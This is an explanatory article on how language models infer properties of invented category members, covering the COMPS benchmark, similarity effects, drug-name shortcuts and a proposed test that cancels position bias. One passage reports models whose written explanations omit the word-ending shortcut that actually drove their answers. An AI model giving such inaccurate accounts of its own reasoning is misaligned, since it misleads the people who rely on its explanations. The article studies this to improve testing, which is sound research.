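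Linyang He and colleagues extended COMPS to 17 languages and tested one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it which of two things has a property, compared the probabilities it gave to true and false sentences, and trained classifiers on its internal state to distinguish the true sentences from the false ones. The probabilities and the classifiers gave highly correlated results, which is some support for using probabilities to measure what a model represents.

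But the test used only real things, with no invented animals or distractors. He and colleagues also compared the probabilities of whole sentences, so a true sentence could score higher partly because it names a more common thing. COMPS avoids this problem.

Probabilities are better than written answers for finding out whether a model has connected the gek with the beaver. But someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot should test its written answers, since those are what users see.

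### Should every member of a category inherit?

COMPS assumes that a category's properties pass to all of its members. Misra himself later questioned this assumption with Juan Diego Rodriguez and Aaron Mueller in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They told four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 9 billion parameters that, for example, dogs are "daxable", and asked whether corgis are too. Because the word is made up, the models could use only the relation between dogs and corgis to answer.

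Half of the 4,032 pairs matched a category with one of its members, and the rest matched it with something outside the category that was either very similar or very dissimilar to it. Rodriguez and colleagues built separate sets of pairs for two measures of similarity, one based on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects and the other on how words occur in text. On the human-derived measure, a bee is closer to "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82), so a model that relied only on similarity would be more likely to extend a property of birds to bees than to penguins.

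The models mostly followed the categories. Rodriguez and colleagues define taxonomic sensitivity as the share of pairs on which a model prefers "yes" for a category member and "no" for an outsider. It ranged from 0.79 to 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5. But the models' preference for "yes" also rose with similarity. The correlation was 0.59 to 0.68 on the human-derived measure of similarity and 0.26 to 0.42 on the text-based one.

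Some of that correlation would appear even in a model that used only categories, because members tend to resemble their category more than outsiders do. The averages within each group are better evidence of an effect of similarity. Among both members and outsiders, the models leaned more toward "yes" for the similar ones, though the average for similar outsiders rarely passed 0.5. Category mostly determined the answer, and similarity made it stronger or weaker.

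Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of a model's internal state that represents "B is a kind of A". Their method, called distributed alignment search, involves swapping part of that state between two runs:

1. Run the model on a pair that should get a "no", such as birds and orchids.
2. Run it on a pair that should get a "yes", such as birds and robins.
3. Copy part of the state from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer changes to "yes".

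The method uses 3,000 questions to learn which directions in the model's activations to copy. The score is the share of swaps that give the answer expected if those directions represented category membership.

With the human-derived similarity measure, the four models' best scores were 0.80 to 0.85. Rodriguez and colleagues then tested the same directions on pairs where similarity and category conflict, because a member is unlike its category or an outsider resembles it. The scores fell to between 0.63 and 0.67. Directions that represented only category membership should have worked about as well on these pairs, so the authors conclude that the models' representations of category and similarity are entangled. The drop was smaller with the text-based measure, from 0.86–0.90 to 0.81–0.85.

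Similarity affects people's judgments too. Hampton and Cannon (2004), in *Category-based Induction*, describe a 1998 study in which Steven Sloman asked people to extend a property of all plants to particular kinds of plant. People were more confident about flowers than about mosses, though anyone who accepts that mosses are plants should find both inferences equally certain.

Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say their results cast doubt on the assumption in earlier work, including COMPS, that property inference is purely taxonomic. A model that is less sure about penguins than about robins may be departing from logic in the same way people do. The comparison with people is incomplete, though, because Sloman did not ask about things outside the category, for example whether bats share a property of birds.

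This objection is weaker when the animal is invented, because nothing suggests that a wug is an unusual beaver. In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic give a similar example, in which someone who hears that a friend has a new kind of dog called a muffelet can infer that it probably barks.

Even so, people do not reason through categories as readily as the example suggests. Murphy and colleagues taught people made-up hierarchies and timed their answers to questions about them. If people worked through a hierarchy one level at a time, questions that spanned more levels should have taken longer. This happened in only one of four experiments, and they conclude that people can reason this way but find it difficult and avoid it when possible. A large model that passed every COMPS item might therefore be more consistent than people are.

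### Having knowledge and using it

A model can encode which category something belongs to and still fail to use that information. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven language models with versions that had further training on images and text. They gave each model a description of a scene and yes/no questions about it. They replaced specific words in the questions with more general ones, so a question about a dog might become one about a canine, a mammal or an animal.

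The image-trained versions did better in six of the seven pairs, although the test contained only text. But when Qin and colleagues asked the models directly whether, for example, a cat is an animal, the two versions did about equally well in most pairs. Their internal representations of the category hierarchy were also nearly the same. So the extra training seems to have helped the models use knowledge they already had.

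The COMPS-QA failures look like a similar problem, since the same models did well in the statement format. A low score on the question format alone cannot show whether a large model lacks the fact, fails to connect it to the invented name, or makes the connection but still chooses its answer by position.

Qin and colleagues also scored strictly, giving a model credit for an item only if it correctly answered both the original question and four variants about the wrong category. A model that always says "yes" scores zero, and one that guesses at random passes 1 item in 32. They also reported how often models answered the general question correctly after passing the specific one, which separates a failure to use the category from a failure to understand the scene.

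### Larger models can still take shortcuts

Size alone has not guaranteed success on this kind of problem, as the largest GPT-3 model's below-chance score on the hardest COMPS items showed.

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) added facts about eight invented entities to the training text of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The text never stated that the entities formed a family tree of categories, but a model could work this out from their shared properties. The models extended a new property of one entity to its closest relative, but with the same added text, larger models favored that relative less.

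Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize individual facts so quickly that they need the categories less. This result concerns what models learn during training, whereas a COMPS prompt states the category outright, so it does not imply that larger models would do worse on COMPS. In a separate experiment with two 1-billion-parameter models, examples in the prompt could override the categories learned in training.

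Mo and colleagues, including Misra, found a different shortcut in much larger models. They invented drug names by adding real endings to made-up stems, as in "dimicillin", and asked ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, what the drugs were. The four possible answers included the definition suggested by the ending and "non-existent drug". The models chose the suggested definition more often for these names than for names with made-up endings, such as "dimiglimto". The effect was stronger in the larger models than in those with 7 billion parameters, although the models differed in more than size.

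Guessing that a word ending in "-cillin" refers to an antibiotic is reasonable, because drug names use such endings to indicate the type of drug. The mistake is to treat the invented drug as real. Tests of property inheritance must therefore use invented names that contain no clues of their own.

Asking the models to reason in writing made them more cautious about invented drugs but also slightly more likely to reject real ones. Testers should therefore run a current model both with and without written reasoning, since the results may differ.

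Reading a model's explanation is not a reliable way to detect a shortcut. Mo and colleagues asked three 7-billion-parameter models to explain their answers about 70 invented drugs. Qwen2.5 chose the suggested definition 41 times, but only 8 of those explanations mentioned the ending. The count was 2 out of 42 for Meditron, a version of Qwen2.5 with medical training, and 12 out of 26 for OLMo-3. A model that chooses the first name might likewise give an explanation about beavers without mentioning the name's position.

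### A test that a fixed position cannot pass

The protocol below is an inference from these studies, and none of them used it in this form.

1. Check the underlying fact. Ask "Which has a flat tail, a beaver or a gorilla?" and then ask again with the animals in the other order. Set aside the items that the model gets wrong, and report how many there were.
2. Ask about the invented animals: "A gek is a beaver. A wif is a gorilla. Which one of them has a flat tail?" The right answer is "gek".
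3. In a separate conversation, swap the animals but leave the names in place: "A gek is a gorilla. A wif is a beaver." The right answer is now "wif".
4. Count the item as correct only if both answers are right.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the statement format, and report the two formats separately.

Step 3 swaps the animals rather than the sentences because swapping the sentences would leave "gek" as the right answer both times, and a model biased toward that word would pass. With the animals swapped, a model that always chooses the same name or the same position gets exactly one of the two answers right.

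If the prompt includes solved examples, they should be the same in both versions. A model that copies the position of the right answer in the examples will then also fail one of the two versions. The table shows the percent scores imaginary models would get if they knew all the facts about the animals.

| Model | Average over single questions | Both orders right |
|---|---|---|
| Always infers from the animal | 100 | 100 |
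| Guesses independently each time | 50 | 25 |
| Always picks the same position | 50 | 0 |
| Infers on 60% of items, guesses on the rest | 80 | 70 |
| Infers on 60% of items, picks by position on the rest | 80 | 60 |

The last two models differ clearly on the stricter score but not on the average. With 256 independent items, a model that guesses would usually score between about 20% and 30%, so a score well below that is a sign of bias.

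For a similar reason, Bylinina scored mirror-image items together on a test of visual knowledge. In one training run, picture-based word representations seemed to raise accuracy by about 5 points when the right answer was a word that had one, and lower it by about 5 when the wrong answer was. The model was biased toward sentences with those words, and the effect nearly disappeared when Bylinina counted the mirrored items as pairs.

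The items that a model fails are useful too. Suppose that it infers on a share *I* of the items, guesses on a share *G* and picks by position on the remaining share *P*. Then:

both right = I + G/4

one right = P + G/2

neither right = G/4

Subtracting the third line from the first gives *I*. If a model gets both orders right on 70% of items, only one right on 20% and neither on 10%, we estimate that it infers on 60%, guesses on 40% and never picks by position. This calculation depends on step 1, because a model that has learned that gorillas have flat tails would get both orders wrong without guessing. It also assumes that the model only infers, guesses or picks by position.

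If the model's probabilities are available, the tester can estimate the strength of the bias on each item. Let *s* be log p(gek) − log p(wif) after the question, with *s*₁ for the version where the gek is a beaver and *s*₂ for the version where it is a gorilla. If knowledge about the animals (*k*) and a fixed bias toward "gek" or its position (*b*) simply add together, then:

s₁ = b + k and s₂ = b − k

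k = (s₁ − s₂)/2 and b = (s₁ + s₂)/2

For example, if *s*₁ is −0.5 and *s*₂ is −2.5, the model answers "wif" both times and fails the item. But *k* is 1 and *b* is −1.5, so the model did use its knowledge of the animals, and the bias outweighed it. A model with no such knowledge would have a *k* near zero.

The statement format needs a substitute when probabilities are unavailable. One option is to ask about each name separately, with questions such as "Does a gek have a flat tail?" and "Does a wif have a flat tail?" Each order requires two correct answers, so a model that guesses at random passes both orders only 1 time in 16, and one that always answers "yes" never passes.
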